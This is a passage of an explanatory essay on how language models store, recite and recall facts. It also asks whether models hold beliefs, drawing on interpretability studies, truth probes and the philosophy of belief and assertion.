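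About four facts in five also had a second, longer route through deeper layers. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether models use these second routes in ordinary runs or whether they are left over from training. Still, they call the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading". If facts are spread across layers, that would also explain why earlier work found that researchers can often change a fact by editing layers other than the ones where their tracing located it.

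The roles of attention and feed-forward blocks also seem to depend on the type of model. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that early feed-forward blocks matter most in GPT and Llama models, while early attention blocks matter more in Qwen models. This result is less secure because they used 100 facts per model, and one of their tests showed almost no effect from disabling Qwen's attention blocks until they switched to a stronger method of disabling them.

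Some facts hold only for a time, such as who is president of the United States. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined four models on prompts in which a date determines the right answer. The date both changed the activations at the subject to suit the year and acted directly on the last word. On most prompts, both routes contributed, and their effects added up. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, likewise describe recall as the sum of several mechanisms. So when a model recalls a fact, several parts of the network often each have a small influence on which of the rival answers it chooses.

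### Reciting a passage word for word

Given the words "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, of number four," the open model OLMo-2 continues with "Privet Drive, were proud to say that they". At each step, the text so far makes the next word very likely, so the model doesn't need to find an attribute of the Dursleys. This process depends on the wording, so the model presumably answers a question about where the Dursleys live by going from their name to the attribute instead.

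Researchers have mapped recitation in less detail than factual recall, and the usual test measures only its outcome. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo-2 the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of passages from its training text. They counted a passage as memorised if the model correctly predicted all of the next 48 tokens. Then they looked for the parts of the weights that recitation depends on.

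### Removing recitation from the weights

A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts a text. If each setting of the weights is a position in a landscape, the loss is the height of the ground there. Around the trained model's position, the ground soon rises steeply in some directions and stays nearly level in others. *Curvature* measures how sharply the ground bends upwards in a given direction.

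For a single memorised passage, the curvature is high, because a small change to the weights can stop the model from reciting it correctly. But the average over many texts can be low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 texts, and that another has a curvature of 100 for one memorised passage and 0 for the other 999 texts. Their averages are 1 and 0.1, so the second direction is much flatter overall, even though it matters far more to that one passage. The weights that serve only a few passages should therefore lie in directions that are flat on average.

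To find those directions, Merullo and colleagues split each of the relevant tables of weights, W, into a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ.

Each piece has size cᵢⱼ, responds to one pattern vⱼ in the incoming activations, and pushes the output in one direction uᵢ. Its curvature is approximately λᵢμⱼ, where μⱼ measures how strongly the pattern occurs in a large sample of text and λᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is to that push. The researchers ranked the pieces by curvature, kept the top ones that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this in the feed-forward blocks of only three of the model's 32 layers. They didn't need memorised passages to rank the pieces, but they did use them to choose which layers to edit.

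| Task | Score before the edit | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting passages from the training text | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia questions with a relevant Wikipedia page supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Working out whether a logical expression is true | 76.4% | 81.2% |

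Other tests gave a similar ranking. The edited model's scores were 66% to 74% of the original's on arithmetic, 74% to 86% on facts recalled from memory, 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text, and 95% to 106% on logic. The damage could be as narrow as one wrong addition. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both versions of the model correctly worked out 80 and 160 and wrote the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original then gave the correct total, 260, while the edited version gave 220.

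Recalling a fact therefore depends more on narrowly used parts of the weights than reading it off a page does. But facts are also much sturdier than recited passages, which fits the idea that many different prompts can reach them. Rarely mentioned facts suffered most. Accuracy on the largest city of a country barely changed, while accuracy on the chief executive of a company fell by 78%. (The researchers estimated how common each kind of fact was from an older model with different training text, so the ranking is approximate.)

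The model may not have merely memorised its arithmetic, since a precise method for adding numbers would also look flat on average if only sums used it. Merullo and colleagues admit that they can only speculate about which explanation is right. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, suggests that a model can combine memorisation with a method. That model has a component for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5, which is like an entry in a memorised table. The component is active when the model works out 36 + 59, the year of a citation or values in a spreadsheet, so the model applies the entry wherever it is needed.

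### Sixty questions about recall and reasoning

Another way to separate two abilities is to disable the parts of the network that each one uses and check whether the other still works. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) tried this with 30 recall questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and 30 reasoning questions. Some of the reasoning questions were linguistics olympiad puzzles, including one in which the solver has to work out the grammar of Chickasaw, a Native American language, from seven translated sentences and then translate new ones. The researchers identified the parts of the network that responded differently to the two sets of questions and disabled them.

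| Disabled parts | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Those associated with recall | −15% | −2% |
| Those associated with reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts of equal size | −2% | −2% |

This is the pattern one would hope for, but 30 questions are very few. Each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a fall of 14 or 15 points amounts to four or five answers. If four answers changed, and each was as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, all four would get worse one time in sixteen. The falls of 2% are smaller than one answer, so they must be averages or relative changes of some kind, which Fartale and colleagues don't explain. They also don't report testing the disabled model on questions that weren't used to choose what to disable.

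The questions have a problem that adding more of them wouldn't fix. A Chickasaw puzzle differs from a question about France in length, language and the reasoning it requires, so the parts of the model that respond to it may only be handling unfamiliar words. In another reasoning question, the model was told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. A model that has stored where Paris is can answer that from memory.

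The paper's summary goes further than its results. It describes a consistent pattern across the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, but the experiments used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It also places recall in the early and middle layers and reasoning in the deeper ones, but the layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, and those that favoured recall ranged from 3 to 25. Sixty questions are enough to suggest that recall and reasoning are separate in one model, but not to measure the separation or locate it. The curvature experiment, which edited layers 23 to 25, is better evidence that one can damage recall and leave much reasoning intact.

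### Whether to answer at all

A network can continue any prompt, but chatbots still decline some questions. Whether they decline depends partly on whether the name in the question is familiar.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into many *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Many features each respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

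Some features were active almost only for known names, and others for unknown ones. One of the features for unknown names responded to the made-up names of a player (Wilson Brown), a film ("20 Angry Men") and a Beatles song ("Turquoise Submarine").

Ferrando and colleagues then changed these features while the chat version of the smaller model answered questions about 100 unknown names. The model declined to answer almost every time when they strengthened the unknown-name feature, and far less often when they altered the weights so that it could no longer produce that feature. Strengthening the feature also made the attention blocks draw less on the subject, which interferes with the step that reads out the attribute. An unfamiliar name thus seems to both encourage a refusal and obstruct recall.

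The unmodified model declines to answer a question about a player named Wilson Brown. When researchers strengthen the known-name feature, the model makes up an answer. This change adds no information about any such player, only the kind of signal that familiar names produce.

This can also happen without any tampering. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. A name like Michael Jordan activates known-name features, which suppress the default and let the model answer. But because these features respond to the name, a familiar one like that of Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, can suppress the refusal even if the model hasn't stored the requested fact. The model then makes up a plausible answer.

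The default refusal may not work the same way in every model. In Gemma, strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, while removing the unknown-name feature had a much larger effect. This suggests that Gemma refuses when it detects an unfamiliar name, rather than by default until it recognises a familiar one. Under either mechanism, familiarity doesn't guarantee that the stored fact is right. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the model confidently puts the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic.

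Some refusals have little to do with missing knowledge. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly and declined 147. It declined only questions about things more recent than its training text, and nearly all the recent questions mentioned a year. It never declined a question about an obscure older fact, though it got two-thirds of those wrong. When asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars, it confidently gave a wrong name instead of Rod Steiger. The model had apparently learned to decline questions with recent dates rather than questions it couldn't answer.

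Kazei also pushed the model's activations towards or away from refusing. Pushing away from refusing turned most refusals into confident inventions but left correct answers intact. Pushing towards refusing made most wrong answers begin like a refusal, with a word such as "As", but only about a third of them went on to decline. Forcing the model to start with that word worked equally well. The push therefore changed how the reply began without changing what the model had stored. The model is tiny, with 1.7 billion weights, and larger ones may well rely on better cues than a date.

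### Between a slogan and a principle

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) defines understanding as a grasp of how things connect and distinguishes three levels of it. *Conceptual* understanding links different descriptions of the same thing. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model said it was the bridge. *State-of-the-world* understanding connects such features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. *Principled* understanding replaces a collection of facts with a compact rule that produces them.

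The best-known evidence for the third level is *grokking*. A network may only memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly start to get new examples right. Its internal workings usually become simpler at this point, as if it had replaced a long list of answers with a method.

On this scale, reciting the opening of a novel needn't involve understanding at any level. Answering "Apple" to a question about Beats Music belongs on the second level, because "Beats Music" brings up many associations and differently worded questions can select the right one. But Beckmann and Queloz may be generous in calling this an internal model of the world, since a link that leads from Tom Cruise to his mother but not from her to him is a very small part of such a model. Answers that change correctly with the date in the prompt are better evidence of one. The levels also coexist within one network,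 so it makes more sense to ask which level produced a particular answer than to assign the whole network to one.

A model can store a claim as an association even when the claim follows from principles. For example, it can connect the name of Fermat's Last Theorem with "true" and "Wiles" in the same way as it connects Beats Music with Apple.

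## What is the difference between believing a claim and repeating it?

People can also believe the same claim in different ways. Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, points out that mathematicians firmly believed Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved it. They believed it first as a well-supported conjecture and later as a theorem. The proof changed their grounds for believing it and let them derive new theorems from it. Sperber thinks the word "belief" covers two different mental states, as "jade" covers two different minerals.

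An *intuitive* belief is one that a person treats as plain fact and reasons from freely, without thinking about why they hold it. For example, you hear the doorbell and believe that somebody is at the door. A *reflective* belief depends on a second belief that justifies it. Sperber writes this second belief as V(R), where R is the claim and V is a *validating context*, such as a proof or an authority. Suppose a railway employee tells you that the last Sunday train to Oxford leaves at 11:45. You intuitively believe that someone who should know told you this, so you reflectively believe that the train leaves then. You may also store the time as a plain fact and remember it months later without remembering who told you.

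Sperber also distinguishes beliefs by how well the believer understands them. His examples in *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing* (Sperber, 2010) include Joan, who believes that coal burns, and Bill, who knows little economics and believes that a budget deficit is bad. Joan's belief has *propositional* content because she knows well enough what follows from it in ordinary situations. Bill may be just as sure of his belief, but its content is *semi-propositional* because he has little idea what it commits him to.

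The two distinctions allow four combinations, but Sperber argues that nobody holds a half-understood claim intuitively. Suppose young Lisa, who thinks "Sun" is the name of one object, hears her science teacher say that there are millions of suns. She can store the thought that there are millions of "suns", whatever the teacher means by that, but she lacks the concept she would need to store the claim itself. Keeping the word in quotation marks also stops her from using the claim freely as a premise, which could lead her to contradict herself without noticing. Similarly, a child who first hears of negative numbers accepts them on her teacher's authority, and after enough exercises she treats them as plain fact.

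The anthropologist Maurice Bloch doubts that the distinction is so clear. He puts compost on his cabbages without thinking about it, and notices that he can't fully explain how compost helps only when they fail to grow. Sperber replies that people can understand a claim well enough for practical purposes without being able to answer a philosopher's or a biochemist's questions about it. That seems right, but it means that whether someone half-understands a claim depends on what she needs it for.

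A deeper objection is that a half-understood belief is just an ordinary belief with a definite content. A speaker can use a word with the meaning it has for someone else, as the philosopher François Recanati explains in *Deferential Concepts*. A pupil who asks whether Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches means what her teacher means by the word, even if she hardly knows what a synecdoche is. On this view, Lisa's sentence about suns means what it means for an astronomer, so she has an ordinary belief with that content, and we don't need a special kind of belief to describe her case.

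Borrowing a concept only works if the chain of borrowers ends with someone who has mastered it. The chain for "vegetative electron microscopy" apparently leads back to a misread page or a mistranslation, so an author who copied the phrase from an earlier paper had no expert to rely on.

Sperber and Recanati are partly talking about different things. Lisa's sentence may have a definite meaning even though she can't draw most of the conclusions an astronomer would draw from it. For a language model, the ability to draw such conclusions is easier to test than whether the sentence has a definite meaning.

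### What carries over to a model

A model can half-understand a claim, roughly as Bill does. For example, GPT-4o could state the rational root theorem but did not detect when an exercise swapped the numerator and the denominator. A model may also borrow meanings from the people who wrote its training text, as a pupil does from her teacher. One could object that a pupil intends to defer to her teacher, while a model may not intend anything.

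The validating context carries over less well. Someone who believes a claim on authority also believes that the authority is reliable. Training can favour text from reliable sources without leaving a second belief of this kind in the weights. The model may have stored that Fermat's Last Theorem is true and kept no record of where it read this. If someone asks for its reasons, it can mention Wiles's proof, but only after it has already answered. The claim is then like the time of the Oxford train after you have forgotten the railway employee. (A document in the prompt is different, because the model can read who wrote it and take that into account.)

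If a model holds half-understood claims without a validating context, it does something that Sperber thinks people don't do. He warned that a mind that held claims this way could contradict itself without noticing. GPT-4o often contradicted itself when it judged its own examples of a concept, although there may be other reasons for that.

But a memorised claim is often not much like an intuitive belief either, because people can use their intuitive beliefs freely as premises. The model trained on a single biography of each invented person could recite Anya's employer and still fail to answer a question about it. The fact was isolated from the rest of what the model could do, just as quotation marks isolate Lisa's sentence about suns, though the model's isolation was an accident of how the fact was stored rather than a sensible precaution like Lisa's.

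### Is predicting a true sentence the same as believing it?

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that we shouldn't speak of a bare language model's beliefs. The paper compares three prompts. "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is about a real event, "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" is about a fictional one, and "Twinkle twinkle" is hardly about anything. In all three cases, the model supplies words that are likely to come next. Sentences that state a fact, Shanahan writes, are "not special to the model itself in the way they are to us".

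Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. If the two were the same, someone who knows that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would also know a fact, but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state one. An encyclopaedia also contains the fact about Burundi, but nobody thinks the encyclopaedia believes it. Shanahan argues that a believer must be able to revise its beliefs in light of evidence from the world, and that a bare model has nothing outside its text to check claims against.

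In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects some readers' interpretation of this as a claim that language models are nothing but text predictors. He asks when the word "belief" fits, and thinks it fits better as developers give a system images, web pages, the ability to run programs and eventually a body. Unlike a simple chatbot, a person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look, and what she says depends on what she finds. A model that submits a proof to Lean and rewrites the steps that Lean rejects comes closer to this. By Shanahan's standard, "belief" suits that process better than it suits the same model's one-word answer about Fermat's theorem.

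The comparison with a nursery rhyme also understates how differently a model handles facts and recitation. When Merullo and colleagues removed part of OLMo-2's weights, the model could hardly recite passages any more but still answered most trivia questions, so a stored fact is not simply a short recitation. This doesn't fully answer Shanahan, because the experiment didn't distinguish facts about the Moon landing from facts about Frodo.

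Another reply is that models know the capital of France, since they reliably give the right answer, and that whoever knows something believes it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) set out this argument in *Are Language Models Rational?* and find it too simple. A reliable answer shows only that the model carries the information, in the way that snow can carry tracks showing which animals have passed without knowing that they did.

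Hofweber and colleagues instead define a belief as a state that is defective if it is false. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, there is something wrong with believing that you are, but not with imagining it. On this view, a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, because a false internal state that improved its predictions would not be defective. Fine-tuning the model for truthful answers, connecting it to a camera or choosing its training text for truth can make accuracy part of the function of its internal states. Hofweber and colleagues admit, however, that human raters reward what they *think* is true.

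This view arguably has the odd consequence that two models with the same weights can differ in whether they have beliefs. Suppose one developer trains a model on some text because the text is true, and another trains an identical model on the same text because it is cheap. The two models end up with the same weights and give the same answers, but only the first would count as having beliefs. Perhaps that is how the word "belief" works, but the distinction wouldn't help anyone predict what the two models will do.

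### Four requirements

A third reply is that Shanahan draws a conclusion about how a system works from what its developers trained it to do. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that evolution selected humans for reproducing, and humans still manage to track the truth about many things. A model might likewise track truth as a means of predicting text. To find out, they would look for something in the activations that marks sentences as true or false, and they would call it belief-like to the extent that it meets four requirements:

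- *Accuracy*: it marks true sentences as true, at least on settled questions that the model should be able to answer.
- *Coherence*: it gives the same verdict when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, gives the opposite verdict on the negation, and also works for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and plants.
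- *Use*: the model relies on it when producing text. Suppose that researchers alter the activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" counts as false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out into the rain instead of an umbrella, it was using that representation.

None of these is enough alone. For instance, "most Westerners believe this" would match the truth on nearly every settled question and would also be fairly coherent.

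Herrmann and Levinstein wrote their requirements for a representation that covers many claims, but a single claim, that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, can illustrate them. GPT-4 meets the accuracy requirement on this claim because it named her correctly.

It is less clear whether GPT-4 is coherent about this claim. It couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, although that question is about the same relationship. But failing to retrieve a name is different from rejecting a claim, and the model might well answer yes to "Is Tom Cruise the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer?", which supplies both names. If it answered no, it would be incoherent in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense. The reversal curse is therefore firm evidence that the model can't always retrieve the claim, but weaker evidence that it gives conflicting answers about whether the claim is true.

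Nobody can judge uniformity from a single claim. One would have to use truth probes to compare how the activations mark this sentence with how they mark sentences about rivers or chemistry, and outsiders can't inspect GPT-4's activations.

The model uses the claim about Tom Cruise's mother when a question starts from him, but apparently not when a question starts from her, unless the prompt states the claim. A person could conceivably hold such a one-way belief, though it would be unusual. Researchers who study *belief depth* measure how far a claim spreads into related answers, usually with claims they have planted themselves.

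### Predicting decisions from one number

A model can also believe a claim more or less strongly. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a *credence*, and Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to read it off the probabilities that a model gives to its next words. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, as(p), and do the same for all the ways of saying no, ds(p). The credence is

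cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose that a model, asked whether p is true, gives a probability of 0.72 to versions of "yes", 0.08 to versions of "no" and 0.20 to evasions such as "As an AI, I can't comment". Its credence in p is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. The formula leaves out the evasions because they neither affirm nor deny p. But a model that had learned to repeat "yes" without believing p could also score 0.9, and Hofweber and colleagues note that the method fails for a model that lies.

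A slogan shouldn't affect what a model recommends or bets on, so it helps to ask about those too. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this with nine models. They assumed that a model has some degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, that a patient has chronic kidney disease. Nobody can observe z directly (statisticians call such a quantity a *latent variable*), but if it exists, it should show up in everything the model says about the patient. For a yes-or-no decision j, such as whether to screen the patient, their formula is

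logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds, z / (1 − z). The number βⱼ measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief, and together with αⱼ it fixes the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. Suppose, with invented numbers, that β = 2 and that this tipping point is z = 0.2. The model would then recommend screening 16% of the time when z is 0.1 and 94% of the time when z is 0.5. The formula is deliberately simple. A more flexible one could fit almost any behaviour, and then a good fit would mean very little.

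Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three areas:

- patients, described by age, weight, blood pressure history and so on, who may have kidney disease;
- moments in games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf;
- social science experiments, where the model had to say which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

Each model received 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for decisions. Some of the decisions were the same choice in different words. For example, screening a patient if the chance of disease is at least 20% is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point if not. It is also equivalent to treating a missed case as four times as bad as an unnecessary screening.

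The researchers then inferred z from a model's three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They tested the predictions on cases they had not used to fit the formula. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made no noticeable difference.

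The weaker models also behaved differently depending on the wording, and often needed more confidence before they would accept a bet. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model that Smolin and Wilder examined closely. For the best models, the probability they stated when asked captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so asking for a probability is a convenient way to measure their confidence.

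*Interpretationism* is the philosophical view that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. The capable models do well by that standard, at least in these three areas. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

The study is also limited as evidence about memorised claims, because the models were judging evidence in the prompt, not recalling facts. Every prompt about a patient contained the patient's details, and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. A model that worked out the probability afresh each time would therefore look just as consistent as one with a lasting belief. By contrast, a question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer supplies no evidence about her son. If researchers asked a model to bet on half-remembered facts in the same 16 ways, its answers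 might well be less consistent.

Part of what looks like a model's belief may last only as long as one conversation. For two of the models in their study, Smolin and Wilder sampled five lines of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from which line of reasoning the model had written.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

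In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that some sentences can be true even though nobody can sensibly assert them. One example is "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which is true whenever it is raining and the speaker doesn't believe it. The usual explanation of this puzzle, known as *Moore's paradox*, is that someone who asserts a claim presents herself as believing it, so the second half of the sentence contradicts what she implied by asserting the first. Someone who reads the sentence aloud from a worksheet implies nothing about her own beliefs. Moore's paradox is therefore a useful way to test whether a model distinguishes asserting a claim from repeating it.

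In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in October 2026 on 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed". They described a speaker called Robin who sincerely adds "but I don't believe that" to each statement, and asked the models whether what Robin says makes sense. Overall, the models accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than plain contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences didn't make the models as a group more willing to accept them, so they had not just memorised that a particular phrase is wrong.

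The researchers then kept the words but changed the situation. A teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds, "but I don't believe that." When the models reasoned before answering, they accepted this 53 percentage points more often than the sincere version. Acceptance of an ordinary sentence rose by only 6 points in the same setting. The classroom setting didn't raise acceptance when Robin said something of her own, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that." The models could evidently tell repeating from asserting when they judged somebody else.

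On the *belief norm*, a speaker should assert only what she believes. On the *justification norm*, she should assert only what her evidence supports. The two conflict if, for example, Robin has seen good engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. She may then say "It's safe, but I don't believe it" under the justification norm but not under the belief norm, which instead allows her to say that the walkway is unsafe. Zheng and colleagues asked language models what Robin would be likely to say in 12 such situations. The Qwen, Gemma and Claude models mostly followed the belief norm, while the K2 models fitted both norms about equally well when they reasoned first.

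But the models didn't apply the same norm consistently when they interpreted what Robin had said. Many answered that she would never say "It's safe, but I don't believe it" in the walkway case, and then, when given that sentence, named the walkway case as a likely explanation. Reasoning made this mismatch more common. The models' written reasoning may show why. When they had no context, they cited Moore's paradox, or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief, in 70% of their chains of thought and went straight to "no". Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer, but here it fits the other results. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. What the models say about assertion may therefore be partly memorised too.

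The questions were also all about Robin. A model that expects Robin to assert only what she believes may not follow that rule itself, so these results don't make its "yes" about Fermat's theorem evidence of a belief. The belief norm would permit a model to assert anything it believed, however poor its grounds. The justification norm would be stricter about memorised claims, but how strict depends on whether having read a claim in reliable text counts as evidence when the reader can no longer say where they read it.

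## Can a model's activations show which claims it treats as true?

A model's answers depend on the wording of the question and the role the model is playing, so researchers have looked for a method that doesn't rely on its answers. They run a statement through the model and use a truth probe to judge, from the activations alone, whether the model treats the statement as true.

### Building a truth probe

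Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe and rebuild a probe by Azaria and Mitchell, who collected 6,084 labelled statements on six topics, including animals, companies and inventions. The statements include "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). The probe reads the activations in one chosen layer, and only at the last word, because information flows only forwards and the word "Libya" can't affect the activations at "Tripoli".

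Each statement is now a list of numbers, h, with a label. The standard simple probe is a *logistic* classifier, which computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w·h + b.

w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its own weight, b shifts that sum, and p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that p is near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones, without changing the language model.

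Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two activations and fitting has produced w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. If the sentence about Tripoli gives the activations (1.5, 0.5), then z = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 and p = 0.88. If the sentence about Rome gives (0.2, 1.4), then z = 0.4 − 1.4 − 0.5 = −1.5 and p = 0.18. The probe gets both right.

A large model may have 8,192 activations per word in each layer, and researchers call the direction that w picks out in this 8,192-dimensional space a *truth direction*. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), introduced an even simpler way to find one, which is to subtract the average activations of the false statements from those of the true ones. More elaborate probes don't seem to help. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four kinds of probe and found that logistic classifiers were among the best and small neural networks did worse.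 It also found that accuracy was highest in the middle layers.

A probe has thousands of adjustable weights and can fit its training examples by chance, so researchers test it on a topic it hasn't seen. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30B using every topic but one, then tested them on the one left out. Apart from capitals, accuracy in one late layer ranged from 73% for animals to 88% for cities. Accuracy for capitals was 97%, but many of those statements overlapped with the ones about cities. They kept the best of ten probes each time, which slightly inflates these figures.

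*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe's success depends on what the model learned in training, by replacing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. Each probe's score was the chance that it rated a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights and 1.0 with the real ones, which shows that the probes were detecting something training had put in the activations.

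### Why predicting text might produce a truth direction

Training rewards a model for predicting the next word, whether or not the text is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) suggests that representing whether statements are true helps a model predict text, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that registers the first claim as false can better predict the second.

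They built a toy world to test the idea. Each text has four items, a subject and its attribute followed by another subject and its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise the program picks both at random. Consider a model that has memorised all the correct attributes and has to predict the last item. If it ignores whether the first pair was correct, the best it can do is give the correct attribute a probability of

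ρ + (1 − ρ) / |A|,

where |A| is the number of possible attributes. If it does take the first pair into account, it can be nearly certain in truthful texts and spread its bets in the others. When |A| is large, this improves its average prediction by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ) bits.

That is a full bit when half the texts are truthful, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues found that a one-layer model developed a truth direction even when 99% of its training texts were truthful. The model memorised the attributes within about 1,000 batches of examples, but at that stage it predicted the correct attribute whether or not the first pair had been correct. A probe could not separate true texts from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or a million examples, when the separation appeared abruptly. At roughly the same time, the model's predictions became less confident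 after a false first pair. The truth direction never appeared in this model when every training text was truthful.

The truth signal is built from the memorised facts. At the second subject, the model's attention block averages what the model computed from "France" and from "Paris". Their contributions partly cancel if the two match the memorised pair, and leave a larger remainder if they don't. The model then rescales its activations to a standard size, so a smaller remainder gives the prediction about Churchill a larger share of the total and makes it stronger. The model therefore compares the attribute in the text with the memorised one, and in this toy world the true attribute is just the one that the training text usually gives.

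There is less evidence from real text. In a collection of news articles, annotators had marked 2.09% of event mentions as certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.090%. But such annotations record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a strike that was called off counts as false even if the article reports it accurately. The result therefore shows that denials cluster, which is not quite the same as false statements clustering.

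An experiment on Llama 3 8B supports the idea better. The model had to complete a statement about the language someone speaks. After two false statements of this kind, the probability it gave the correct word was about 4.5 times lower than after two true ones. Shifting its activations along the truth direction tended to raise that probability again.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) gave an earlier account based on groups of speakers. In its toy experiment, a probe could predict whether a model's answers would be truthful only if the speakers in the training text fell into a truthful group and an untruthful one. The four-item texts contain no speakers or styles, so those aren't strictly necessary. Ravfogel and colleagues regard their mechanism as one possible route, and real models may well use several.

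### "The earth doesn't orbit the sun"

A probe that detects truth should reverse its classification when a statement is negated. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on all their lists of plain statements except "Scientific Facts". The probes classified 82% of the statements on that list correctly, but only 37% of their negations. A score so far below 50% suggests that the probes were partly detecting whether words such as "earth" and "sun" are associated, regardless of how the sentence relates them. Even after Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training examples, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 57%.

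Bao and colleagues attribute these failures to the language models rather than the probes. They fitted probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but worked on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. The trend is clear, though "worked" meant only a ranking score above 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes fitted on single statements also generalised to statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well to "or" on some topics.

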